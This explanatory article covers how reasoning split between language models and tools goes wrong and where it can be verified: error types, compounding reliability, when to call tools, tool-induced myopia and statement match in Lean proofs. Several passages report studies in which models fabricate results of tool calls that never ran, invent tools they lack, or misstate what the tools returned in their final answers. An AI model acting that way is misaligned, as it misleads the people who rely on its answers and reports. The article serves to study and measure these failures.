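# Where verification must happen when reasoning is split between a model and its tools

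## How a chain of reasoning is divided between a model and its tools

A language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude can write out long stretches of reasoning this way, but they have no information about events after their training and can make mistakes on arithmetic that a pocket calculator gets right. So developers connect models to tools, which are separate programs such as search engines, calculators, code interpreters (which run a program and return its output) and proof checkers (which test every step of a formal mathematical proof). In the resulting hybrid chain, the model writes some steps of the reasoning and tools carry out the others.

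Anyone who relies on the final answer is trusting that the model requested the right operation, that the tool performed it correctly, that the retrieved documents were true, and that the answer matches what the tools returned. Checking one of these can leave the others unchecked.

### The loop

The model never runs a tool itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a division of labor between the model and the ordinary software around it, the runtime. One pass goes like this:

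1. The runtime sends the model the user's question, along with a list of the available tools and the form of input each one takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives the inputs (the arguments) to run it on.
3. The runtime runs the tool.
4. The runtime adds the tool result to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The model continues from there, with another call or with a final answer.

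Tools do not always run in the developer's own runtime. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before the developer receives anything.

Engineers also call the runtime a harness or scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an "agent" means testing the model and the harness together. It defines the trace (or transcript, or trajectory) as the complete record of a run, including its reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results, and distinguishes it from the outcome. For example, a trace can end with "Your flight has been booked" while the airline's database holds no reservation.

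A compact notation for all this comes from Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, who studied models that solve mathematics problems with the help of Python code. Each step is a triple (r, c, o): r is the reasoning text, c is the call and o is the result. A run of n steps is then

(r₁, c₁, o₁), (r₂, c₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, cₙ, oₙ), followed by the answer.

The model generates each r and c from the question and everything earlier in the run. The tool produces o from c alone. In that work c is always code, but the same notation works equally well when c is a search query or a database lookup.

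The model writes every part of the triple except o. The tool's only input is c, so a Python interpreter has no access to the user's question and cannot flag a program that answers a different one. The model receives a description of the tool and the result but, as Anthropic notes, never the code that implements the tool.

The practice of dividing reasoning between a model and its tools took shape in 2022. In *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022), a model alternated written thoughts with Wikipedia lookups. In *PAL* (Gao et al., 2022), a model wrote a program and a Python interpreter did the calculation. A few months later, *Toolformer* (Schick et al., 2023) trained a model to choose which tools to call, when, and with what inputs.

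The early experiments used models far weaker than today's, but they still show clearly what changes when a model hands off computation to a tool. Gao and colleagues took grade-school word problems and replaced one number in each with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy with written-out reasoning fell from 65.6% to either 20.1% or 23.1% (the paper gives both figures). When the model instead wrote programs for an interpreter to run, accuracy fell only from 72% to about 61%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, so the failures were mostly in the arithmetic, which the interpreter took over. They describe the computation as accurate "given the correctly generated program", which the model still has to write.

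Search had a more mixed effect, replacing one kind of error with others. Yao and colleagues labelled by hand 50 failed runs with Wikipedia access and 50 without, all on questions that require combining facts from several articles. Without the tool, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures. With it they accounted for none, but 23% of failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and the share due to faulty reasoning rose from 16% to 47%. Overall accuracy on those questions was slightly lower with the tool (27.4% against 29.4%).

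### Five types of error, in one example

Suppose a company's revenue rises from 200 million to 260 million while prices rise 25%. A manager supplies the two revenue figures and asks how much revenue grew in real terms, meaning after removing inflation. The Dallas Fed's *Deflating nominal values to real values* sets out the standard method, which is to divide the later figure by the ratio of the two price indexes. Here that ratio is 1.25, so real revenue is 260/1.25 = 208 million, and real growth is 208/200 − 1 = 4%.

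A correct run takes two steps. In the first, the model reasons that it needs the price rise (r₁), calls a search engine (c₁) and gets back a page that gives 25% (o₁). In the second, it reasons that it should divide (r₂), sends the calculation to a code interpreter or calculator (c₂) and gets back 208 million and 4% (o₂). Then it writes the answer. Each way this run can fail leads to a different number.

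| Error type | Definition | In the revenue example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification error | The model puts the wrong question to a tool, or omits a call it needs | The code computes 260/200 − 1 and ignores prices | 30% |
| Execution error | The tool receives the right question and computes or returns the wrong thing | A faulty calculator rounds 1.25 up to 1.3 before dividing | 0% |
| Source error | A retrieved document or dataset is false, outdated or incomplete | The page gives a price rise of 15% | 13% |
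| Acceptance error | The model believes a wrong tool result or rejects a right one | The code returns 4%, but the model keeps a 5% from its own reasoning | 5% |
| Reporting error | The answer misstates what the tools returned or what happened in the run | The answer turns a real gain of 8 million into "8%" | 8% |

The 30% is nominal growth, and the interpreter computed it correctly, so running the code again gives the same result. Someone has to compare the code with the question to find the problem, which is harder when the wrong method gives an answer close to the right one. For example, subtracting 25 from 30 gives 5%, which looks plausible. In *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran eight systems with and without tools and found that code execution slightly lowered average accuracy on two standard mathematics sets. They argue that code helps only if the model first turns the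 problem into the correct procedure. They inferred this from the scores and did not test it separately, but it fits the arithmetic results from *PAL*.

The calculator's fault is a silent error, meaning a wrong result that arrives in the expected format with no error message. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly distinguishes explicit failures, such as timeouts, from failures that return a success-like status with empty, truncated or corrupted content. Even a tool that works as designed can produce silent errors. The calculator that Schick and colleagues gave their model always rounded to two decimal places, which leaves a growth rate of 0.04 unchanged but would turn 0.004 into zero.

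With the source error, every program works correctly. The search engine returns the page unchanged, the interpreter divides 260 by 1.15 to get about 226 million, and the answer reports the resulting 13% accurately. The trace looks the same as that of a correct run except for one figure, and only comparison with other evidence can show that the figure is wrong.

Xu and colleagues document many acceptance errors in which a model calls a tool and then ignores its correct result. In one problem, the task was to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors for every combination of the four models and four problem sets. The opposite mistake is to accept a wrong result, such as the calculator's 0%. Revenue rose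 by more than prices did, so real growth must be above zero. A run that ends in 0% therefore contains two errors, the calculator's wrong result and the model's acceptance of it, and catching either would have prevented the wrong answer.

A model can do every earlier step correctly and still make a reporting error in its final answer. The error need not be a wrong number. An answer that claims two sources for the 25% after a single search also misstates the run. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long sequences of requests to simulated web services. On the 20-part tasks, excluding two groups of tasks with many versions that no model passed, 77% of failing runs had made all the required changes correctly and failed only on the final answer, which had a wrong value, a missing field, or no formal submission. This shouldn't be read as a general rate, because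 two of the nine simulated environments produced 167 of the 169 cases, and a missing field is less clearly a reporting error than a false statement is.

Published classifications divide tool failures differently, mostly because they are designed to grade the agent. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, gives its human annotators three labels: choosing the wrong tool, giving it the wrong input, and misinterpreting correct data. The first two are specification errors, and the third covers both acceptance and reporting. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), whose tasks resemble the revenue example, separates an agent that never identifies a tool to use from one that identifies the right tool but doesn't call it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme with separate headings for invocation, input, execution and the interpretation of output. None of these lists of tool failures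 has a heading for a false document. That is reasonable for scoring a model, but a reader deciding whether to believe the 13% needs that heading.

### Why checking one link is not enough

Each of the obvious checks would catch only some of the five wrong answers. Repeating the calculation on a second calculator catches only the 0%. Looking up the official inflation figure catches only the 13%. Comparing the answer with the last tool result catches the 5% and the 8%, but misses the other three because they match what the tools returned.

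A simple calculation puts a size on the problem. Suppose the chain has five links, one for each type of error, and each link holds with probability 0.95 independently of the rest. The answer is right only if all five hold:

P = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If one link is made perfect, for example by replacing an unreliable calculator with one that never errs, the chain's reliability rises by about four percentage points, to 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. For the whole chain to reach 95%, every link would have to hold about 99% of the time.

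When some links are less reliable than others, perfecting the weakest one improves the chain most. If one link holds 70% of the time and the other four hold 95% of the time, the chain succeeds 57% of the time. Perfecting the weak link raises that to 81%, while perfecting one of the strong links raises it to only 60%.

Small differences in accuracy per step matter more in longer chains. The chance of completing every step without an error drops below one half at the 14th step if each step is 95% accurate, and at the 69th if each is 99% accurate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues from this relationship that small gains in step accuracy can greatly extend the length of tasks a model can finish. The derivation assumes constant accuracy and independent steps, but in the paper's own experiments accuracy did not stay constant over a long task.

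Independence often fails as well. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering tasks an agent's next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Because errors cluster, the same number of them spoils fewer runs, which can make long chains more reliable than the product suggests. At the reported rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If that many errors were scattered at random, 37% of 20-step runs would have no errors, compared with 53% when they cluster at the reported rates.

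Wan and colleagues tested the product rule. They measured how often each model passed each subtask alone, multiplied the rates, and compared the result with the pass rate on actual chains of 20 subtasks. The product predicted a 41.4% pass rate, but the models achieved 74.4%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which ignored intermediate mistakes that nothing later depended on. They also suggest that a model that handles the early parts of an environment tends to handle the later ones. They do not separate the two effects, so the 33-point gap does not measure dependence alone. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right. The 77% is a baseline for thinking about chains and should not be used to forecast any particular one, especially where a check and the step it covers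 tend to fail together.

Bunching also makes the end of the chain a poor place to look for errors. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the final step looked correct on its own. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 95 failed runs in full and mark where each one first went wrong. The median first error came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible after another two thirds of the run.

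## Deciding when to call a tool and what to ask it

Runs tend to go wrong early, and the model makes the earliest decisions. Before any tool returns a result, the model decides whether to call one, which one to call, what arguments to give it and, if the call is a program, what assumptions to build into it. A mistake in any of these decisions is a specification error.

### What a correct result guarantees

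A working interpreter guarantees the result of the program it was given, not that the program answers the question. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, print a run that shows the difference. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open-weight model, was counting arrangements, where two arrangements count as the same if a symmetry turns one into the other. Burnside's lemma gives the number as an average:

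N = (1/|G|) × Σ Fix(g)

Here |G| is the number of symmetries and Fix(g) is the number of arrangements that the symmetry g leaves unchanged. N is a count, so it must be a whole number. The model's written derivation gave 2420/32 = 75.625, which proved that it contained a mistake. The model then made its only tool call, a Python program that used the same wrong counts and discarded the remainder when dividing. Python ran the program correctly and returned 75, but the right answer was 88.

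The tool call looked like a check, but it relied on the same assumptions as the derivation it was supposed to test. Cheng and colleagues had trained a model to run code throughout its reasoning and feed each intermediate result back in, and that model reached 88.

*CausalVerify* (2026) measures how often code that runs is wrong. Seven models made 700 attempts to write programs that estimate causal effects from data. In 274 attempts no program ran, which is easy to notice. The other 426 produced programs that ran, but 66 of these (15.5%) failed to give the right result. The strongest models did better, with at least 93% of the running programs from Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini giving the right result, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o. The share of failures that stay hidden also varies with the type of problem. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*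 (2026), 39.1% of failed first attempts at constraint problems still ran to a result, while every failed attempt at planning problems did.

Running the model again does little to correct a misread question. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested coding agents on 50 tasks, with five runs per task. GPT-5 failed 19 of the tasks on all five runs, even though it submitted a solution every time. The same happened with Claude on 7 tasks and Llama 4 on 33. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that the model has read the task correctly.

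### Whether to call

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven models answer the same questions without a tool, with a compulsory call, and with a free choice. The benefit of a call on question x is then

Δ(x) = s_tool(x) − s_none(x)

where s is the score of the answer, from 0 to 1. Leaving cost aside, a call is worth making when Δ(x) is positive.

One task was to describe 500 names and terms from real chat logs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 0.61 without web search and 0.76 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched on 30% of the questions and scored 0.72. It would have scored 0.81 if it had searched only where searching helped, which was on 61% of the questions. Given the same choice, Mistral Small never searched and Llama 3.2-3B always did.

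Search barely changed the average score of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026 (0.85 without, 0.86 with), because it improved some answers and made others worse. Taking the better of the two answers each time would have raised the average to 0.94. That figure overstates what deciding well when to search could achieve, because GPT-5.5 samples its answers at random, and picking the better of two random attempts would raise the average even if search had no effect.

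A model can be wrong when asked whether it needs a tool. GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need. For most of the open-weight models, a small classifier using the model's internal activations predicted need better than the model's own statement did. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar signal and uses it to cut unnecessary calls while keeping accuracy on hard tasks.

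Merely offering a model a tool can lower its accuracy. On a set of hard contest problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 66% to 58% when Python was available, even though it made almost no calls. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that having tools available disrupts the model's reasoning.

An unnecessary call usually wastes time and money, while skipping a necessary one leaves the answer unsupported. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested for the second error with prompts that each showed a table of five candidates with one value missing. Under the instructions, a missing value meant unknown, not false, and the model could make one lookup that would reveal it. In 33 of 512 responses (6.4%), Qwen3-32B skipped the lookup and gave a definite answer anyway. In one trace, it stated the rule correctly, then treated the missing value as a no.

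Bronder could find these cases without an answer key. A separate program tried every permitted value in the empty field, and if the right answer changed with the value, any definite answer was unsupported. In 64 such cases, the program flagged 21 responses. Eleven of these were right by luck, so checking accuracy alone would have missed about half of the skipped lookups. When the program forced the lookup, the ten wrong answers became right and the other 11 stayed right.

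Bronder replayed the 33 unsupported answers from the larger experiment. The model withdrew its original answer in all 33 cases when a tool result ruled it out, but changed none when given a result in the same format with no information in it. This suggests that the new evidence caused the withdrawals, rather than the extra turn. Of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported answer, 29 did so on only one of two attempts. Repeating the prompts would therefore expose many of these skipped calls, though repetition did little for the misread coding tasks.

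Gemma 4 made the lookup in all 512 responses, so the failure isn't universal. The tasks are also artificial, and the detection method needs a complete list of possible values, which is rarely available for an open web search.

Some models report results from calls that never took place. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older agents and found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of it happened because a model could write a call and a final answer in a single reply, and the runtime would accept the answer without running the call. Cutting the reply off at the end of the call would prevent these cases. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) required every answer to come from executed code. Only smaller models fabricated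 an execution in that study, and they did so rarely.

### Which tool to call

Sometimes the right tool is missing, and the model ought to say so. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) took 296 tools, wrote queries that only the matching tool could answer, and then withheld that tool. The model had no tools in one version of the test and an irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

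Qwen2.5-7B failed 34.8% of the time when it had no tools and 54.7% of the time when it had an irrelevant one. Yin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, to train it to reason in writing before calling tools, and the failure rates rose to 90.2% and 100%. The same training without written reasoning raised them to only 41.4% and 63.6%. Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised both rates.

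Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely tied to the increase. But the version that reasoned in writing also learned much more from its training. Its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28. The reasoning version's extra inventions might come from how much the training changed it, rather than from the reasoning itself. Comparing the two versions at equal scores would help separate these explanations.

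The Qwen3 models, which can switch written reasoning on and off, showed a smaller effect. With no tools available, the 8B version failed on 4.1% of queries (12 of 296) with reasoning off and 5.4% (16 of 296) with it on. With an irrelevant tool available, it failed on 36.2% with reasoning off and 56.8% with it on. So a model can reason in writing and still seldom invent tools, but it may be much worse at ignoring irrelevant ones.

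Telling the trained Qwen2.5 model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest refusal lowered it to 55.8%, but the score for ordinary tool use also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. A runtime can reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but if the model also writes the imaginary tool's output, someone has to compare the answer with the runtime's log to catch it.

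### Arguments and assumptions

An argument can have the right form and still be wrong, as when a model requests the weather in Manchester but the user asked about London. Gurram measured the effect of such errors by intercepting the first tool call in a run and replacing one argument with a wrong but valid value. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. The experiment did not measure how often models produce wrong arguments themselves.

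Three language models acting as judges almost missed the effect, estimating an increase of 2.5 points. Their reference answers described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") but did not contain the correct values. Gurram's checking program detected the error by working out the correct call from the user's question and comparing it with the call that ran.

When the call is a program, its assumptions can be harder to check than a simple argument such as a city. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) examined interactive tools that models built to answer what-if questions about data. Depending on the model, 35.5% to 81.9% of the tools that displayed properly got at least one part of the question wrong. The goal and the constraints were among the weakest parts for every model. One question covered only weeks with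 fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions. The generated program applied that limit when it computed baseline values, but fitted its predictive model to all the weeks. The error was visible only in the code, because the controls still worked and the numbers still updated.

Stronger models make few such mistakes when the question is complete. Ran and colleagues tested models on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6%. Code helped with problems such as finding a particle's diameter from an equation whose correction factor depends on the diameter. Without code, models often stopped after one round of substitution, while programs repeated it until the value settled. The best models' remaining errors were mostly of judgement, such as using a standard method where the conditions of the problem ruled it out, sometimes against explicit instructions.

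The 97.6% is a score on well-posed questions, because Ran and colleagues had removed the ambiguous ones. Everyday requests leave more unsaid, so some specification errors start with the person who asks. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), participants wrote the instructions from which a model generated code. With unstructured instructions, the code failed an average of 21.5 of 33 hidden tests. That average fell only to 19.7 when participants were asked to list constraints and assumptions, but it fell to 11.4 with a detailed specification of the required behavior.

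### When to stop

A model that stops calling a tool too early can lose most of the tool's benefit. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 329 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling groups or coloring graphs under fixed rules. With Python and general-purpose solvers, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 80.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 18.5% to 70.5%. These runs allowed up to eight rounds of tool calls, and when Pati and colleagues cut the recorded runs off after four, accuracy fell by as much as 37 points. The models didn't know their limit, so they might have used four rounds better if warned.

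But more calls don't always help. In *PRUNETIR*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) counted calls that returned an error message while Qwen3-8B worked on contest problems. Runs with a correct answer contained 2.0 such calls on average, and runs with a wrong answer contained 14.6. Hard problems could explain both the errors and the wrong answers, but Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that deletes failed calls from the conversation once the model has fixed the error. If two further attempts fail, the method goes back to before the error and tries a new call, and if that keeps happening, it temporarily suspends the tool. With this method, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, and the average number of calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2.

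This stopping rule depends on error messages. The Burnside program ran without one, so the rule would have left it alone.

### Tool-induced myopia

A model can also call the right tool and get a correct result, but then use that result in place of reasoning that the problem required. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) call this tool-induced myopia in *From Proof to Program*. To study it, they built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition mathematics problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 selected the problems, and in a check on 40 problems, two human annotators both agreed with 76.2% of its selections.

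They tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without a code interpreter, and used four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of problems with the right final answer.
- The miss rate is the number of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks, divided by the number of steps in the reference.
- The win rate is how often GPT-5, comparing the two solutions to a problem, preferred the one from a given version of the model.
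- The step score comes from a smaller model, trained on about 800,000 labeled steps, that rates whether each step is correct.

The last three measures cover only solutions with the right final answer. In each pair below, the figure without the interpreter comes first.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Miss rate (%) | Wins for the tool version (%) | Step score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
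| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

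The paper's abstract says that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often". This figure comes from the ratio of GPT-4.1-mini's win rates, 58.6% without the interpreter and 41.4% with it (58.6/41.4 ≈ 1.415), which differ by about 17 percentage points. The tool version won for Claude Opus 4 and, narrowly, for o4-mini. These two models also gained the most accuracy. The other five gained 1.3 points on average.

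The miss rate rose slightly for all seven models. On average, correct solutions lacked 46% of the reference steps without the interpreter and 49% with it. The high rate even without a tool suggests that the measure largely reflects shorter write-ups and different routes to the answer.

With the interpreter, arithmetic mistakes became rarer, while faulty logic, unjustified assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common in nearly all models, which fits the diagnosis. The gap in reasoning also tended to widen with more calls, though problems that invite many calls may differ in other ways. Two of the researchers read 70 solutions that scored as most suspect on the measures and found myopia in 54.3% of them. The rate among all solutions is presumably lower.

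GPT-5 did most of the judging. It chose the problems, looked for missing steps and picked the winners, including in comparisons between its own solutions. The step scorer rated GPT-4.1-mini highest and GPT-5 lowest, though GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems, so the scores don't show which model reasons best. Comparing the same model with and without a tool is safer. The study supports a modest average shift toward less thorough written reasoning in these seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. The tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described above scored only answers, so they don't show whether the same shift occurs in newer models.

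Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. First, they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code results only as hints. GPT-5 rated the resulting solutions better 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Second, they trained the model on pairs of solutions with the same answer, one well reasoned and one that relied on code. That lowered the miss rate from 49.9% to 46.6% and left accuracy slightly higher, at 27.6%.

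### When a search by code is enough

A user who only wants the answer may not care about missing steps, and on average the interpreter made the answer more likely to be right. *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, which covers nine kinds of reasoning task, also reports better results with tools and lists "more streamlined reasoning" as a benefit. This streamlined reasoning may leave out some steps that the other study would count as missing.

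An omitted step matters only if it was needed to know that the answer is right. One PYMATH problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a script over a range of starting numbers n, found solutions at n = 1, 2 and 6, and wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". They are, but the script could not rule out solutions outside the range it tested.

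A short argument fills the gap. The two products that are added use four of the six numbers, so their sum is at least n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2) = 2n² + 6n + 2. The third product is at most (n+4)(n+5) = n² + 9n + 20. The two sides can be equal only if

n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, which is the same as (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0.

So n can't be larger than 6, and a script that tries every pairing for n from 1 to 6 completes the proof. Without the argument that bounds n, the search limit of 6 would be another assumption in the code.

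For other problems, anyone can check the answer directly, however the model found it. Pati and colleagues graded proposed solutions by putting them back into the original constraints, so a schedule that satisfied every rule passed even if the model found it by trial and error. But 30.7% of their problems have no solution, and for those the model can only claim that none exists. If the model adds an extra constraint to its program, a solver can correctly report that the program has no solution even though the user's problem has one.

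## What is left to verify after a computer has checked a proof

A proof checker takes over more of the model's work than any other tool does. A code interpreter guarantees only the result of running the program it receives, while a proof checker such as Lean tests every step of an argument. Once Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean's language follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. The main remaining risk is a specification error, in which the formal statement isn't the theorem the user had in mind.

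Models are now very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. Four models scored 100% in October 2026 on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified mathematics. A month later, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read all of it, but we can know that the theorem is true without doing so.

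### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The type specifies what counts as a proof. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If h is such a function and p is a proof of P, then h(p) is a proof of Q. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks this step by confirming that h takes proofs of P and that p is one. Long proofs consist of many such steps, and the kernel checks them all.

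The rest of Lean only helps people and models produce the proof object. They usually write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression", and the tactics build the object. A tactic can have a bug and a model can guess, but the kernel rejects the object if any step is invalid. A reader therefore doesn't need to trust the proof's author, but still has four things to check:

- The formal statement must mean the same as the informal one. This agreement is called statement match.
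- The definitions behind the statement must be the usual ones, or at least suit the purpose. A theorem about "prime" numbers is worth little if the file defines "prime" wrongly.
- The proof must use only acceptable axioms. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard ones. A file can add more, and the placeholder "sorry", which marks a missing proof, works like an axiom that proves anything.
- The kernel must work correctly, and the files it checked must be the published ones. Rebuilding everything from source and running a second, independently written kernel reduces both risks.

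Programs can do most of the checking of axioms and builds. The audit *ProofGate* examined 635 proofs by two AI provers and found that none contained "sorry". Eleven of the 197 proofs by one prover, Kimina, used a command that runs compiled code and accepts its output, so they also depend on Lean's compiler. The audit also found that the supposed proofs released for a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were the benchmark's input statements.

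Statements and definitions are harder to check, even when experts prepare them. *Ground False* audited 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a benchmark for translating mathematics into Lean. It found that 28% were false and another 27% were not false but still didn't match the original.

The model that finds a proof may also write its formal statement. OpenAI released ten research results in August 2026, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explained that the model had formalized each argument itself. The release lists the twelve main theorems, the file containing each one and the axioms it uses. This leaves a reader with twelve statements to compare instead of 249 pages, as noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out.

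### Provable statements with the wrong meaning

A single wrong symbol can make a false claim provable. Suppose x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5. Then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, changed the 45 to 51 and gave the false step to Kimina's autoformalizer, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. It produced a statement equivalent to this:

For every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

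Lean accepts a proof of the translated step, even though the step contains 51 where the correct number is 45. The only mistake in the translation was to make x a natural number instead of a real one. When the step contained the correct 45, the autoformalizer made x real. Since 3¹ = 3 and 3² = 9, no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the conclusion cannot fail, and the same proof would work with any other number in place of 51. Mathematicians call such a statement vacuous. One way to detect a vacuous statement is to look for an example that satisfies all its hypotheses.

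Lean's definitions can similarly turn a false step into a theorem. Another false step was that 1/(n² + 5n + 4) equals 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)), which fails at n = 0, where the two sides are 1/4 and 1/6. But Qwen Plus, a general-purpose model, made n a natural number, and Lean's division of natural numbers discards the remainder. Both sides are then 0 for every n, so the false identity can be proved. Lean also defines x/0 as 0, so a formula can have a value in Lean where it would be undefined in a textbook.

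A statement can also be true, non-vacuous and nearly empty of content. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, start from the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum (a set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded). They give three Lean versions, which amount to the following:

| Version | Conclusion, for a continuous f on a compact set K | Status |
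|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If K is nonempty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | True |
| Missing hypothesis | The same, without requiring K to be nonempty | False when K is empty |
| Swapped quantifiers | If K is nonempty, then for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) | True, because x can equal y |

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, and a prover can prove both the faithful version and the swapped one. The English sentence doesn't mention that K is nonempty either, so its most literal translation is the false one. Whether a formal statement matches the English one therefore depends on what mathematicians take for granted as well as what they write.

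Some ways of building translators encourage these mistakes. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that repairs its translations using only Lean's error messages often drops or trivializes a hypothesis to make the error go away. Questions cause another problem, because a theorem has to assert something. To translate "find x", a model must either insert an answer or claim only that some x exists. Systems that translated in a single step inserted an unverified answer 70.9% of the time, and a staged process that also checked meaning reduced this to 2.7%.

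### Comparing what two statements imply

Mohammad and Sheikh test statement match without a reference translation. They assume that two statements mean the same if they imply the same things and the same things imply them. For a candidate statement F and a set of test statements, or probes, they define two sets:

Φ⁺(F) = the probes P for which Lean can prove F → P

Φ⁻(F) = the probes P for which Lean can prove P → F

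Both directions matter because a candidate that is too strong still implies everything the original does. The test works as follows:

1. A program alters the informal statement in a known way, for example by dropping a hypothesis or swapping two quantifiers.
2. A language model writes probes that should separate the original from the altered version, and labels each with whether the original implies it.
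3. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and a filter removes any that are not well-formed.
4. Lean spends up to 30 seconds on each implication between the candidate and a probe.
5. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well the results match the labels. The method accepts a candidate at 0.93 or above, rejects it below 0.78, and sends anything in between to a person.

They tried the method on more than 2,000 pairs of informal and formal statements, many with deliberate errors. It caught 89.6% of the wrong translations while rejecting 3.0% of the right ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a language model asked to compare the two statements directly caught 63.3%, and checking whether Lean could prove the candidate caught 41.2%. Checking only that the candidate was well-formed caught 11.4%. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives the 41.2% as the figure for this last check.)

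The errors in that test came from the same kinds of alteration that guided the probes, which probably helped the method. Mohammad and Sheikh also tested 384 translations that a model had produced. The method's agreement with expert labels was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That was close to the 0.81 between two experts and well above the language model's 0.58.

In tests, 19.4% of one autoformalizer's translations had the wrong meaning. If the method's main detection rates held for these translations, it would catch about 174 of the 194 wrong statements in every 1,000 and reject 24 correct ones. Of the 802 it accepted, 20 (2.5%) would still be wrong.

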